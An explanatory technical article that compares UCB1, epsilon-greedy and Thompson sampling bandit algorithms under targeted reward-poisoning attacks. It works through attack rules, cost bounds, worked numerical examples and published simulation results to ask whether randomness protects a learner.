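# Does randomness in a bandit algorithm protect it against targeted reward poisoning? UCB1, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling compared

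## The three learners, the attacker, and where chance enters

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner (in practice a computer program) repeatedly chooses among N options, or arms. After each choice, it observes only the reward from the arm it chose. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look alike but pay out at different rates. Thompson, who first studied the problem in 1933, was thinking of clinical trials, where a doctor must choose a treatment for the next patient with little evidence from earlier ones. Websites now use bandit algorithms to place advertisements, recommend films and order search results.

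Bandit algorithms learn from rewards, so someone who can alter the rewards can change what they learn. This is called reward poisoning. Some bandit algorithms follow a fixed rule and others choose partly by chance, and it seems plausible that chance would make an algorithm harder to manipulate. Comparing UCB1, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling is a reasonable way to check, because these three popular algorithms differ considerably in how they use chance.

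### The bandit problem and regret

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the running example of a news website that picks a headline to show each arriving reader and observes whether the reader clicks. *LOLA* (2024) treats the same task in a form close to real practice, where the arms are different headlines for one article, each round shows one headline, and every headline has a constant click-through rate.

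Suppose a site has three headlines for an article, and readers click on them 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, though the site does not know these rates. Each headline is an arm, and arm i has a true mean reward μ_i, so μ_1 = 0.30, μ_2 = 0.20 and μ_3 = 0.10. The bandit is stochastic, meaning that each arm has one fixed reward distribution and every reward is an independent draw from it. Work on attacks usually also assumes that rewards are σ-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that values far from the mean are no more likely than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Clicks, which are 0 or 1, satisfy this with σ = 1/2.

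The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward that the learner loses by not playing the best arm throughout. If I_t is the arm played in round t, the regret after T rounds is

R_T = E[ Σ (μ_best − μ_{I_t}) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Strictly, this is the pseudo-regret, which compares true means and ignores the randomness in individual rewards. Showing headline 3 adds 0.2 to the regret each time, and showing headline 2 adds 0.1.

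To keep regret low, the learner must exploit, which means playing the arm with the best record so far. It must also explore, because the arm with the best record may not be the best arm. Consider a site that always shows the headline with the highest average. If headline 1 gets no click on its first showing and headline 3 gets one, headline 1's average is zero and headline 3's will always be above zero. The site never shows headline 1 again and loses at least a tenth of a click every round after that, so its regret is linear in T. A good algorithm has sublinear regret, so its loss per round shrinks towards zero. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) gives the classical result that regret proportional to log T is the best a consistently good algorithm can achieve.

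### Three rules for choosing an arm

All three algorithms begin by playing each arm once. After that they need only two numbers per arm: N_i, the number of times the learner has played arm i, and μ̂_i, the average reward it has observed from that arm.

UCB1 (the letters stand for "upper confidence bound") adds a bonus for uncertainty to each average and plays the arm with the highest total:

play the arm with the largest μ̂_i + 3σ√(log t / N_i).

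The bonus is large for an arm with few plays and shrinks as plays accumulate. It also grows slowly with t, so the learner eventually returns to neglected arms. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) derives the factor 3σ from a general recipe in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey. For n rewards from one arm, the chance that the average falls short of the true mean by more than x is at most exp(−nx²/(2σ²)). Setting x = 3σ√(log t / n) makes this bound t^(−4.5), or about one in a billion in round 101. The total for each arm is therefore an optimistic estimate that very rarely falls below the true mean. For the three headlines, the survey's regret bound for this rule is about 1,870 lost clicks in a million showings. Showing only headline 3 would lose 200,000.

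Epsilon-greedy separates exploring from exploiting. In round t, with probability

ε_t = min{1, CN/t},

it draws one of the N arms uniformly at random. Otherwise it plays the arm with the highest average. The constant C sets how much the learner explores, and the division by t makes exploration rarer over time. If ε stayed fixed, the learner would waste the same share of rounds for ever and regret would be linear. With the shrinking schedule regret is logarithmic, provided that C is large enough for the gap between the best arm and the runner-up. For the three headlines the known proof requires C above 100. The example below uses C = 3 to keep the numbers small.

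Thompson sampling uses chance in a different way. The learner draws a random value for each arm and plays the arm with the highest value. Thompson's original version, for rewards of 0 or 1, drew from a Bayesian posterior distribution over each arm's success rate. Attack research mostly works with a Gaussian version, which Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, a paper that reached its final form in 2024, specifies as follows:

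draw ν_i from a normal distribution with mean μ̂_i and variance 1/N_i, for every arm i, and play the arm with the largest ν_i.

An arm with a low average and few plays has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the highest draw and is played again. The variance depends only on the number of plays, not on the noise level σ.

The table gives all three algorithms the same data after 100 showings and asks what each would do in round 101.

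| | Headline 1 | Headline 2 | Headline 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showings so far | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Clicks | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| UCB1: average plus bonus | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.12 |
| Epsilon-greedy: chance of a showing | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Thompson sampling: standard deviation of the draw | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Thompson sampling: chance of a showing | 51% | 26% | 23% |

UCB1 shows headline 3. That headline has the lowest average of the three, but the average is so uncertain after ten showings that its bonus exceeds 1. Epsilon-greedy explores with probability 9/101, or about 9%, choosing evenly among the three headlines. The other 91% of the time, it shows headline 1. Thompson sampling might draw the values 0.25, 0.36 and 0.19, and would then show headline 2. A second run on the same data could easily pick a different headline, because none has much more than a 50% chance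 of being shown.

### The attacker

Jun and colleagues introduced the model of attack that most later work follows. They describe three parties: the world, which generates rewards; Bob, who runs the bandit algorithm; and Alice, who sits between them. Neither Bob nor Alice knows the true means. Each round then has four steps:

1. The learner chooses an arm I_t.
2. The environment draws a clean reward r_t⁰ from that arm's distribution.
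3. The attacker chooses an alteration α_t, which may be zero.
4. The learner receives r_t = r_t⁰ − α_t and does not see r_t⁰.

A positive α_t lowers the reward. This attacker sees both the chosen arm and the clean reward before acting. Jun and colleagues argue that such access is realistic in large commercial systems, which select arms, collect rewards and update the algorithm in separate modules. An intruder can act where the system matches a reward with its arm or where it sends the pair on for learning. On a news site, for example, an attacker could make the system always show certain articles to readers with certain political views.

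The attacker wants the learner to play one particular arm, the target arm K, whose true mean is lower than that of the best arm. The attack cost is the sum of the absolute alterations:

C(T) = Σ |α_t|, summed over t = 1, …, T.

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) defines an attack as successful if the learner plays the target arm in T − o(T) rounds and C(T) is o(T). Here o(T) means any quantity that becomes negligible relative to T as T grows, such as log T or √T but not T/100. In a successful attack, the target arm's share of the rounds therefore approaches 100% and the average attack cost per round approaches zero. An attack that made the learner play the target arm in half of all rounds would do real damage but would not meet this definition.

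A successful attack forces linear regret, because the learner plays the target arm in almost every round and that arm is worse than the best one. With headline 3 as the target, the site loses a fifth of a click in each of those rounds. The attacker has to lower the rewards of the other arms, which the learner plays less and less often as the attack continues. Raising the target arm's rewards would require a change in nearly every round, so the total change to the rewards would grow linearly. Jun and colleagues simulated an attack that lowers the other arm's rewards on epsilon-greedy with two arms whose means were 0.1 apart. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner played the worse arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without it.

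The headline example also shows that the model allows rewards no click counter could produce. Suppose the attacker starts only in round 101, when the site shows headline 1 and the reader clicks. To pull the average of headline 1 down to 0.10 in a single step, the attacker must subtract 12.9 from the reward, so the learner receives −11.9 clicks. Jun and colleagues place no upper limit on α_t and acknowledge that bounded or discrete rewards need a separate analysis. Much smaller changes suffice if the attacker starts in the first few rounds, when each average is based on very little data.

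### Two kinds of chance

The environment draws the rewards at random (reward randomness), and the learner may also choose its arm at random, given the data it already has (algorithm randomness). The two are easy to confuse because even a learner that follows a fixed rule plays an unpredictable sequence of arms if its rewards are unpredictable.

Reward randomness is the same problem for all three learners, and one quantity, the concentration radius, keeps it under control:

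β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Nn²/(3δ)) ).

Here δ is a small error probability that the analyst chooses. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round after the first N, the average clean reward of every arm i lies within β(N_i) of that arm's true mean. Jun and colleagues prove this in two steps. First, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, shows that an average of n clean rewards misses the true mean by x or more with probability at most 2exp(−nx²/(2σ²)). Second, they divide δ among all arms and all possible numbers of plays, giving 6δ/(π²n²N) to each pairing of an arm with a number of plays n. These shares add up to δ because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6. Setting the bound equal to its share and solving for x gives β(n).

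For the three headlines, with δ = 0.05, the radius is 1.63 after one showing, 0.70 after ten, 0.34 after sixty and 0.10 after a thousand. A single click or non-click gives almost no information about a headline's true rate. The radius shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and it is somewhat larger than it would be for one average at one moment, because the bound has to hold for all arms and all rounds at once.

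The proof doesn't depend on how the learner picks its arms, so the same β(n) applies to UCB1, epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling. β(n) describes only clean rewards. An attacker can use it to judge how far the target arm's average might still drift, and a learner can use it to test whether its data look tampered with.

The three learners differ sharply in algorithm randomness. UCB1 has none if it breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as choosing the lowest-numbered arm. Anyone who has the learner's data can then compute its next choice with certainty, but not the choice after that, which depends on a reward the environment has not yet drawn.

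Epsilon-greedy uses a small and shrinking amount of randomness. With three arms and C = 3, it makes about 69 uniform draws in its first 10,000 rounds on average, most of them early, and by round 10,000 the chance of a uniform draw in any given round is less than one in a thousand. In all other rounds it is as predictable as UCB1. An attacker who alters past rewards cannot change how often the uniform draws occur or which arms they select, because the draws don't depend on the data.

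Thompson sampling makes new random draws in every round, but their distribution depends on the data. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) bounds each draw ν_i to a band of γ(t)/√N_i on either side of the average μ̂_i, where γ(t) = √(2 log(π²Nt²/(3δ))). By the same kind of calculation as for β(n), Gaussian draws stay inside this band in all rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor γ(t) grows extremely slowly, so the band narrows for any arm that the learner keeps playing. After 10,000 plays the standard deviation of the draw is 0.01, and the choice between two well-tested arms is close to deterministic unless their averages are nearly equal. An arm that the learner dropped early keeps its wide distribution, so most of the algorithm randomness in Thompson sampling comes from rarely played arms, including those that an attacker has driven the learner away from.

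### Why chance might protect a learner

The case for randomness comes from a related problem, the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent sets all the rewards and there are no fixed distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi show that a deterministic learner does badly in this setting. The opponent runs a copy of the learner's program to find out which arm it will play next, and assigns that arm a loss of 1. If the learner is about to play arm 1, the opponent gives arm 2 a loss of 0; otherwise arm 1 gets the 0. After n rounds the learner's total loss is n. The total losses of arms 1 and 2 add up to n, so one of them is at most n/2, and the learner's regret is at least n/2.

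A learner that randomises avoids this problem because the opponent can no longer tell which arm to put the loss on. Exp3, for example, chooses each arm with a probability that falls exponentially with the arm's estimated past losses. Its pseudo-regret stays below √(2nN ln N) against any opponent who sets the losses without reacting to its choices. For three arms and 10,000 rounds, that bound is about 257, while a deterministic learner's pseudo-regret can reach 5,000 or more.

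If this argument extends to reward poisoning, randomised learners should take more poisoning to steer, because an attacker can work out exactly how UCB1 will respond to an altered reward but can know only the odds for epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling. Zuo (2020) made a similar guess in the conclusion of an early draft of *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, describing UCB as "perhaps the most easily exploitable algorithm" compared with randomised ones such as epsilon-greedy. The draft's one attack strategy worked only against UCB.

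Reward poisoning differs from the adversarial bandit problem, though. In an adversarial bandit, the opponent sets the real rewards, and the analyst measures regret against them. In reward poisoning, the true means stay fixed, but the attacker changes the rewards the learner observes and incurs a penalty for each change. The learner can therefore have low regret on the observed rewards but high regret on the true ones.

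## What it costs to steer UCB1 and epsilon-greedy

A learner with low regret plays the arm with the best observed rewards almost all the time. An attacker who keeps the target arm looking best can therefore get the learner to play it almost all the time, and the cost of the attack depends on how much tampering this takes. Assume for now that the attacker is strong, meaning one who sees the chosen arm before altering the reward, and that the learner doesn't test for tampering. Let Δ_i be the amount by which arm i's true mean exceeds the target's, or zero if it doesn't.

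The attack would be simple if the attacker knew the true means. Each time the learner played a non-target arm i, the attacker would subtract slightly more than Δ_i from the reward. The learner would then face an ordinary bandit problem in which the target arm has the highest mean. A learner with logarithmic regret would play each of the other arms about log T times, so the total subtracted would be of order (Σ Δ_i) log T. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and use it as a benchmark.

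An attacker who doesn't know the gaps could subtract the same amount A every time, but this works only if A is larger than the largest gap. In a simulation with two arms and a gap of 1, Jun and colleagues found that A = 1.2 made the learner choose the target in nearly every round. With A = 0.8, the learner mostly played the other arm because it still looked 0.2 better than the target. Setting A very high avoids this problem, but the attacker then subtracts more than necessary each time.

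### Keeping the averages below the target's

The solution of Jun and colleagues relies only on averages that the attacker can see. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm i, the attacker lowers the reward by the smallest amount that makes

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K),

where N_K is the number of times the learner has played the target arm. The attacker never touches the target arm's own rewards.

The margin 2β(N_K) allows for sampling error in the target arm's average. With probability at least 1 − δ, that average is at worst one concentration radius too high now and one radius too low later. Since the radius only shrinks, the average never falls more than 2β(N_K) below its present value. Once arm i's average is more than 2β(N_K) below the target's, it stays below the target's until the learner plays arm i again.

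The required alteration follows directly:

α_t = max{0, S_i − N_i · (μ̂_K − 2β(N_K))}.

Here S_i is the sum of the rewards the learner has received from arm i, counting the new reward at its clean value, and N_i includes the new play.

For example, take two arms with normal rewards and σ = 1, where arm 1 has a true mean of 1 and the target arm has a true mean of 0. Set δ = 0.05. The learner plays the target first and receives 0.3, then plays arm 1 and receives 1.4. The radius after one play is 3.12, so arm 1's average must be at most 0.3 − 6.25 = −5.95. The attacker therefore subtracts 7.35 from the reward of 1.4.

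That is a lot for a gap of 1, but most of it is margin, and the attacker gets the benefit later. Whenever the attacker has just altered a reward from arm i, the total spent on that arm so far is

N_i × (clean average of arm i − μ̂_K + 2β(N_K)).

As the learner keeps playing the target, β(N_K) falls, and the excess reduction from the early rounds counts toward the reduction required on later plays of arm i. After a million plays of the target, the margin is only 0.016. By then the attacker has lowered arm i's rewards by an average of little more than the true gap per play, without knowing the gap.

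### The logarithmic bounds

Against epsilon-greedy, this condition is enough to make the learner choose the target in every round in which it exploits. The learner still plays the other arms once each at the start and whenever a uniform draw selects them. With the shrinking exploration schedule, the number of such plays grows like log T. Jun and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost is at most

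Ô( (Σ Δ_i) log T + σN√(log T) ),

where Ô ignores constants and log log T factors. The first term matches the oracle attack. The second is the price of not knowing the means, and it grows more slowly. In 1,000 simulated runs of 100,000 rounds each, the average cost rose in proportion to log t, with a steeper slope for larger gaps.

UCB1 needs a stronger condition, because its bonus would soon bring it back to an arm whose average is only slightly lower. Jun and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ₀ to the margin:

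μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀.

The learner now returns to arm i only if the arm's bonus, 3σ√(log t / N_i), is larger than Δ₀. Solving for N_i shows that this stops once the arm has about 9σ² log t / Δ₀² plays. The full proof puts the number of plays of each non-target arm at no more than 2 + 9σ² log T / Δ₀². Each play costs roughly Δ_i + Δ₀, so with Δ₀ of the same size as σ the total is

Ô( (Σ Δ_i) log T + σN log T ).

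In one simulation, UCB1 under attack played the target arm in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it played that arm 156 times.

These bounds gave no reason to think that randomness helps. The bound for UCB1 is slightly higher than the one for epsilon-greedy, because σ multiplies log T instead of √(log T). But these are upper bounds for particular attacks, and Jun and colleagues had already noticed an attack on UCB1 that changes the rewards less. If the attacker knows T in advance, setting Δ₀ to about σ√(log T) reduces the total change to order Nσ√(log T). They left open whether an attacker who doesn't know T could do as well.

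### Why UCB1 costs only √(log T)

Zuo's 2020 draft contains a short calculation that explains the cheaper attack. Suppose that the learner plays some non-target arm c times in T rounds. At the end, the arm's bonus is 3σ√(log T / c), while the target has so many plays that its bonus is close to zero. For the learner to prefer the target, the arm's average must lie below the target's by at least its bonus. The attacker has to close the true gap Δ as well, so the average must move by Δ + 3σ√(log T / c). Moving an average of c rewards by some amount costs c times that amount, which gives

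cost ≈ c · (Δ + 3σ√(log T / c)) = cΔ + 3σ√(c log T).

Both terms increase with c. More plays reduce the bonus that the attacker has to overcome by a factor of √c, but the number of rewards to shift grows by a factor of c. The attacker therefore keeps the total alteration smallest by making one very large change the first time the learner plays the arm, so that the learner never plays it again. With σ = Δ = 1 and a million rounds, the total alteration is about 12 for one play, 45 for ten and 249 for 124.

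An attacker who knows T can do all of this during the learner's first N rounds, when it plays each arm once. Without knowing T, the attacker can't tell how large the bonus will eventually become. Zuo solves this by increasing the margin exponentially. After n plays of arm i, the attacker makes sure that

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 3σeⁿ.

UCB1 cannot return to the arm until its bonus, 3σ√(log t / n), exceeds 3σeⁿ. This happens no earlier than round exp(n·e²ⁿ). After one play, that is round 1,600 or so; after two plays, it is around round 10⁴⁷. In general, the learner plays each non-target arm at most about ½ log log T times, rounded up. The last alteration of each arm dominates the cost, and the total is

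Ô( Nσ√(log T) + Σ Δ_i ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds for every T at once, which answers the question Jun and colleagues left open. The gaps appear only in a term that doesn't grow with T.

Zuo tested both attacks on UCB1 with two arms over a million rounds. With σ = 1, the costs were:

| Gap Δ | Attack by Jun and colleagues | Zuo's attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 114.4 | 14.5 |
| 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 |
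| 2 | 360.3 | 16.8 |

When the gap rises from 0.1 to 2, the older attack has to change rewards by about three times as much in total, because it must offset the gap on more than a hundred plays. Its totals are close to those the formula above predicts for Δ₀ = σ, which at a gap of 1 is 124 plays at 2 units each. The total for Zuo's attack rises only slightly, and the learner played the non-target arm at most twice in each of its runs.

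No attack on UCB1 can do much better than this. For two arms and large T, Zuo proves that if the attacker changes the rewards by a total of less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T) − 1, then with probability 0.9 the learner plays the better arm more than T/26 times. To see why, suppose the learner played the better arm fewer than T/26 times. In the last round it played the target, the target had more than 25 times as many plays as the other arm, so its bonus was less than a fifth as large. Since the learner still chose the target, the attacker must have offset most of the other arm's bonus, which takes a total change of order √(log T) even if that arm has been played only once.

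The constant 0.22 needs some caution because one line of the proof uses a coefficient of 2.8 where the line before it supports only 2.4. This doesn't affect the order √(log T), which the 2020 draft proves with a version of the argument that avoids the problem. The bound is also loose in practice. With σ = Δ = 1 and a million rounds, it is 0.8, while the lowest attack cost above is 12. It does establish how the cost grows, since the upper and lower bounds differ only by log log T factors. The lower bound holds even against an attacker who knows T, and Zuo suggests that the remaining factor comes from the attacker not knowing T.

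### Why epsilon-greedy costs more

An attacker can steer UCB1 with little total corruption of the rewards because UCB1's exploration depends on its data, which the attacker controls. A single extremely low reward keeps UCB1 from pulling an arm again for a very long time. Epsilon-greedy's uniform draws don't depend on the data, so no reward can stop them.

In round t, once the first few rounds are over, a uniform draw selects any given arm with probability C/t. Adding this up over T rounds gives about C log T plays of every arm. Each of these plays brings in a fresh reward that pulls the arm's average back towards its true mean. For two arms, keeping the average of N₁ rewards from the better arm down at the target's mean requires total alterations of about N₁Δ. Since N₁ is about C log T, the cost is about

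CΔ log T.

A large alteration at the start doesn't get around this. It lets the attacker leave some later rewards alone, but each new play of the better arm uses up another Δ of the alteration. Suppose the attacker alters the first reward from the better arm by 12 units, with σ = Δ = 1 and C = 3. Against UCB1, that is enough for almost a million rounds. Against epsilon-greedy, it is used up once the learner has played the arm 12 times, on average around round 130.

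Zuo uses this reasoning to prove a lower bound. If the attacker changes rewards by a total of no more than CΔ log T / 6, then for large T the learner plays the better arm more than T/4 times with probability 0.8. The proof is based on the last round in which the learner exploits and plays the target. If the attack has worked, this round comes in the second half of the run, and with high probability uniform draws have by then selected the better arm at least ½C log T times. The target must also have the higher observed average, or the learner wouldn't have chosen it, so the attacker must have changed rewards by a total of at least N₁(Δ − 2β(N₁)). For large enough T, the radius β(N₁) is less than a third of the gap, so this total is more than N₁Δ/3, which is at least CΔ log T / 6 because N₁ is at least ½C log T. Together with the upper bound of Jun and colleagues, this shows that the total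 change needed to steer epsilon-greedy grows as Δ log T.

However, the number of rounds that counts as "large enough" can be impractical. With σ = Δ = 1 and C = 3, the radius falls below a third of the gap only after about 10⁸⁰ rounds. With σ = 0.1, the proof requires only a few hundred million rounds. For runs of ordinary length with noisy rewards, counting the forced plays directly is a better guide to the attack cost than the theorem.

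So randomness does protect a learner in one sense, and Zuo's early guess that UCB is easier to exploit than epsilon-greedy is right for long runs. But the protection comes from exploration that ignores the data, which doesn't have to be random. A deterministic learner that visited every arm C log T times on a fixed timetable would require just as much poisoning. Thompson sampling's randomness does depend on the data, and Zuo's bound for it is of order √(log T), like the one for UCB1.

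The protection is also weak, because an attack that needs corruption of order log T still counts as successful. The learner could force the attacker to use more corruption by choosing a larger C, but this would also increase its own loss from exploring. With two arms and no attacker, uniform draws make the learner play the worse arm about C log T times and lose Δ each time, so doubling C roughly doubles both this loss and the corruption the attacker needs.

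### A worked comparison

In an example with two arms and σ = Δ = 1, epsilon-greedy uses C = 3 and both learners run for a million rounds, so log T ≈ 13.82.

For UCB1, the cheapest attack alters one reward. It has to close the gap and cancel the final bonus:

1 + 3√13.82 = 1 + 11.15 ≈ 12.2.

For epsilon-greedy, the exploration probability is min{1, 6/t}, and the cost is the expected number of plays of the better arm times the gap:

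- The learner plays the arm once at the start.
- In rounds 3 to 6 it explores every time and picks the arm half the time, which adds 2 plays.
- From round 7 on, a uniform draw selects the arm with probability 3/t. The sum of 1/t from 7 to 1,000,000 is 11.94, which adds 35.8 plays.

The total is 38.8 plays at 1 unit each. The next table shows the same calculation for a short run and a very long one.

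| Rounds | UCB1: cost | Epsilon-greedy: cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 8.9 | 18.1 |
| 10⁶ | 12.2 | 38.8 |
| 10¹² | 16.8 | 80.3 |

Increasing the number of rounds T from a million to a trillion doubles log T, which roughly doubles the cost of steering epsilon-greedy but raises the cost for UCB1 by less than 40%. Both costs are tiny compared with the roughly one million units of reward the learner loses over a million rounds.

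These figures leave out the safety margins. An attacker who alters only UCB1's first reward has seen just one reward from the target, so a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires a further 2β(1), or about 6.2 units, which brings the total at a million rounds to 18.4. Against epsilon-greedy, the margin adds less than one unit by the end of the run, because the attacker keeps adjusting as the target's average becomes more precise. Chance variation in the number of uniform draws and noise in the rewards can each move the epsilon-greedy figure by about six units in either direction.

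The ranking also depends on the gap between the arms, Δ. Most of the cost of steering UCB1 comes from cancelling the bonus, which doesn't depend on the gap, while the cost of steering epsilon-greedy is roughly proportional to the gap. Leaving out the margins, the two costs are equal at a million rounds when Δ is about 0.3σ. With a gap of 0.1σ, steering UCB1 costs 11.3σ, compared with 3.9σ for epsilon-greedy. The gap at which the costs are equal shrinks slowly as T grows, and is still about 0.2σ at a trillion rounds. On a noisy problem with nearly equal arms, epsilon-greedy may therefore offer no more protection than UCB1 within any realistic number of rounds.

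All of these results rely on unbounded alterations. The attack on UCB1 relies on them most, because it alters a single reward by at least twelve standard deviations. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) later showed that when altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, total alterations of order log T are necessary and sufficient to force linear regret on UCB.

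## Steering Thompson sampling and learners the attacker does not know

Thompson sampling draws a new random value for every arm in every round, so it uses far more randomness than epsilon-greedy. Zuo proved in the 2024 version of the paper that a strong attacker can still steer it with about as little reward poisoning as it takes to steer UCB1.

### Why constant random draws don't help

Suppose the learner has played arm i once, and the attacker has lowered that reward so that the arm's average is G below the target's. The learner has played the target many times, so the target's draw is almost exactly its average. Arm i's draw is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the learner plays arm i only if its draw is more than G above its average. For G = 5, the chance is about 3 in 10 million per round, or 0.3 expected plays in a million rounds.

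The width of Thompson sampling's draws depends only on the number of plays, so poisoning the rewards does not narrow them. But the chance of a draw large enough to close a gap G falls roughly as exp(−G²/2), so a gap of √(2 log T) is enough to keep the expected number of further plays below one. Unlike epsilon-greedy, Thompson sampling does not guarantee a minimum rate of play for an arm that looks bad.

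The calculation for UCB1 carries over with little change. If the learner plays a non-target arm c times, its draws have standard deviation 1/√c, and the attacker needs a total alteration of about

c · (Δ + √(2 log T / c)) = cΔ + √(2c log T).

This is the UCB1 formula with √2 in place of 3σ. It also increases with c, so the attack with the smallest total alteration again makes one large change the first time the learner plays the arm. With σ = Δ = 1 and a million rounds, that change is about 6.3 units before safety margins, compared with totals of 12.2 for UCB1 and 38.8 for epsilon-greedy with C = 3. In this example, Thompson sampling randomises the most of the three learners but takes the least alteration to steer.

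### Zuo's attack and its cost

Zuo's attack works without knowing T. Whenever the learner plays a non-target arm i, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to make

μ̂_i ≤ μ̂_K − 2β(N_K) − 4 exp(N_i) − √(8 log(π²N/(3δ))).

As in the attack on UCB1, 2β(N_K) covers sampling error in the target's average. The last two terms cover the learner's draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, no draw in any round t differs from its arm's average by more than γ(t) = √(2 log(π²Nt²/(3δ))). In the worst case, arm i gets a high draw and the target a low one in the same round, so the attacker needs a margin of 2γ(t), which is at most 4√(log t) + √(8 log(π²N/(3δ))). The exponential term covers the part that grows with t. After one play it is large enough until about round 1,600, and after two plays until about round 5 × 10²³.

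Each non-target arm therefore gets at most about ½ log log T plays, rounded up, and the total cost is

Ô( N√(log T) + Σ Δ_i + N(σ + 1)√(log(π²N/(3δ))) ).

The guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, where one δ allows for unlucky rewards and the other for unlucky draws by the algorithm. Because of the algorithm's randomness, the attacker needs a wider margin and must accept a slightly higher chance of failure, but the total amount by which the attacker changes rewards still grows only as √(log T).

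Zuo simulated the attacks on both learners with two arms over a million rounds. For a gap of 1, the average costs were:

| Reward noise σ | UCB1 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 25.0 |

The order changes with the noise because UCB1 multiplies its bonus by σ, while this version of Thompson sampling does not adjust its draws for σ. The difference comes from this scaling, so a deterministic learner with a differently scaled bonus would show the same pattern.

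At σ = 1, steering Thompson sampling appears to take more than the 6.3 units calculated above because Zuo's attack is designed to work for runs of any length. With δ = 0.05 and the slightly smaller constants in Zuo's proof, the margin is 12.3 units for the draws and 6.2 for sampling error. Adding 1 for the true gap gives 19.5, close to the simulated amount. An attacker who knew that the run would end after a million rounds could reduce the 12.3 units to about 5.

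Zuo also shows that the attack is close to optimal. With two arms and large T, if the attacker changes rewards by at most Δ + 0.1√(log T) in total, the learner plays the better arm more than T/10 times with probability about 0.8. With so little corruption, even an arm played only once wins each draw with probability above T^(−0.1), so the better arm has at least T^0.8 plays by the middle of the run. Spread over that many rewards, the corruption hardly affects the arm's average, and the learner chooses it more than 40% of the time from then on. The proof treats the clean averages as equal to the true means, but sampling error shouldn't change the order √(log T).

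### An attack that works without knowing the learner

Zuo's attacks are tailored to the learner's rule, which an outsider may not know. Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, designed an attack that doesn't need it. The attacker keeps a record of the clean averages, μ̂_i⁰, and whenever the learner plays a non-target arm, subtracts

α_t = max{0, μ̂_i⁰ − μ̂_K⁰ + β(N_i) + β(N_K)}.

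This is a cautious estimate of the gap between the two arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, it exceeds the true gap every time, so every non-target arm appears worse than the target. A learner that is good at finding the best arm then settles on the target.

For a learner whose regret is O(log T) with high probability, Liu and Shroff give a cost of

O( Σ (Δ_i + 4β(1)) log T ).

For epsilon-greedy, this is of the same order as the best tailored attack. For UCB1 and Thompson sampling, it is higher by a factor of √(log T), because the attacker alters every reward from a non-target arm separately instead of making one large change that keeps the learner away from that arm.

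The logarithmic bound should be treated with some caution, because logarithmic regret bounds usually assume a fixed gap between arms. As plays accumulate, both radii shrink and the alteration approaches the true gap, so the other arms eventually look almost as good as the target. UCB1 returns often to an arm that looks only slightly worse. Subtracting a small constant as well would keep the apparent gap from closing.

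Liu and Shroff's simulations are consistent with this. With two arms, σ = 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, their attack had to change rewards by a larger total amount against UCB1 than against epsilon-greedy or Thompson sampling. Against UCB1, it also required a much larger total change than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for that algorithm. Liu and Shroff attribute the larger changes against UCB1 to its continued exploration, since the other two learners quickly settle on the arm that looks best.

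### Why the offline percentages don't rank the learners

An offline experiment in the same paper seems to rank the three learners differently. The learner collects rewards for 1,000 rounds and updates only at the end, as a news site might do overnight. Before the update, the attacker can edit any reward in the log. The attacker tries to make the learner choose the target in the next round with high probability, while keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

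The simulations used five arms, with σ = 0.1. The target arm's mean was 0, and the other means were random numbers between 0 and 1. All 1,000 attacks succeeded. Liu and Shroff report "poisoning effort ratios" below 10% for epsilon-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

Each of these figures is the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the square root of the sum of squared original rewards, so it is not a share of the total reward. If 1,000 rewards are all about 0.8 and the attacker changes three of them by 0.8, the ratio is 5.5%, but the changes amount to 0.3% of the total reward.

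They also don't show which learner is safest, because the attacker had a different task in each case:

- Against epsilon-greedy, the target needed the highest average. The cheapest way to achieve this is mostly to raise the target's own few rewards, so the ratio depends heavily on how often uniform draws happened to select the target.
- Against UCB, the target needed the highest total of average and bonus for one round. A rarely played arm already has a large bonus, so a small push can be enough. The next genuine reward may send the learner back to another arm.
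- Against Thompson sampling, the target had to win the draw with probability 95%. The sampler in the paper also centres its draws on μ̂_i/σ² instead of μ̂_i. At σ = 0.1 this magnifies every difference between averages a hundredfold, which leaves almost no exploration.

UCB had the lowest ratio here but required the most corruption in the online experiment. Neither result measures how much corruption an attacker would need to control the learner for a long time after an offline update.

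### Learners designed for adversarial rewards

Targeted attacks work even on Exp3 and similar algorithms, which randomise specifically to cope with an opponent who sets the rewards. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) proves that an attacker can make any no-regret bandit algorithm, meaning one whose regret is sublinear, choose the target in T − o(T) rounds while changing the rewards by only o(T) in total. It also proves a matching lower bound on that total for attackers who don't tailor the attack to the learner.

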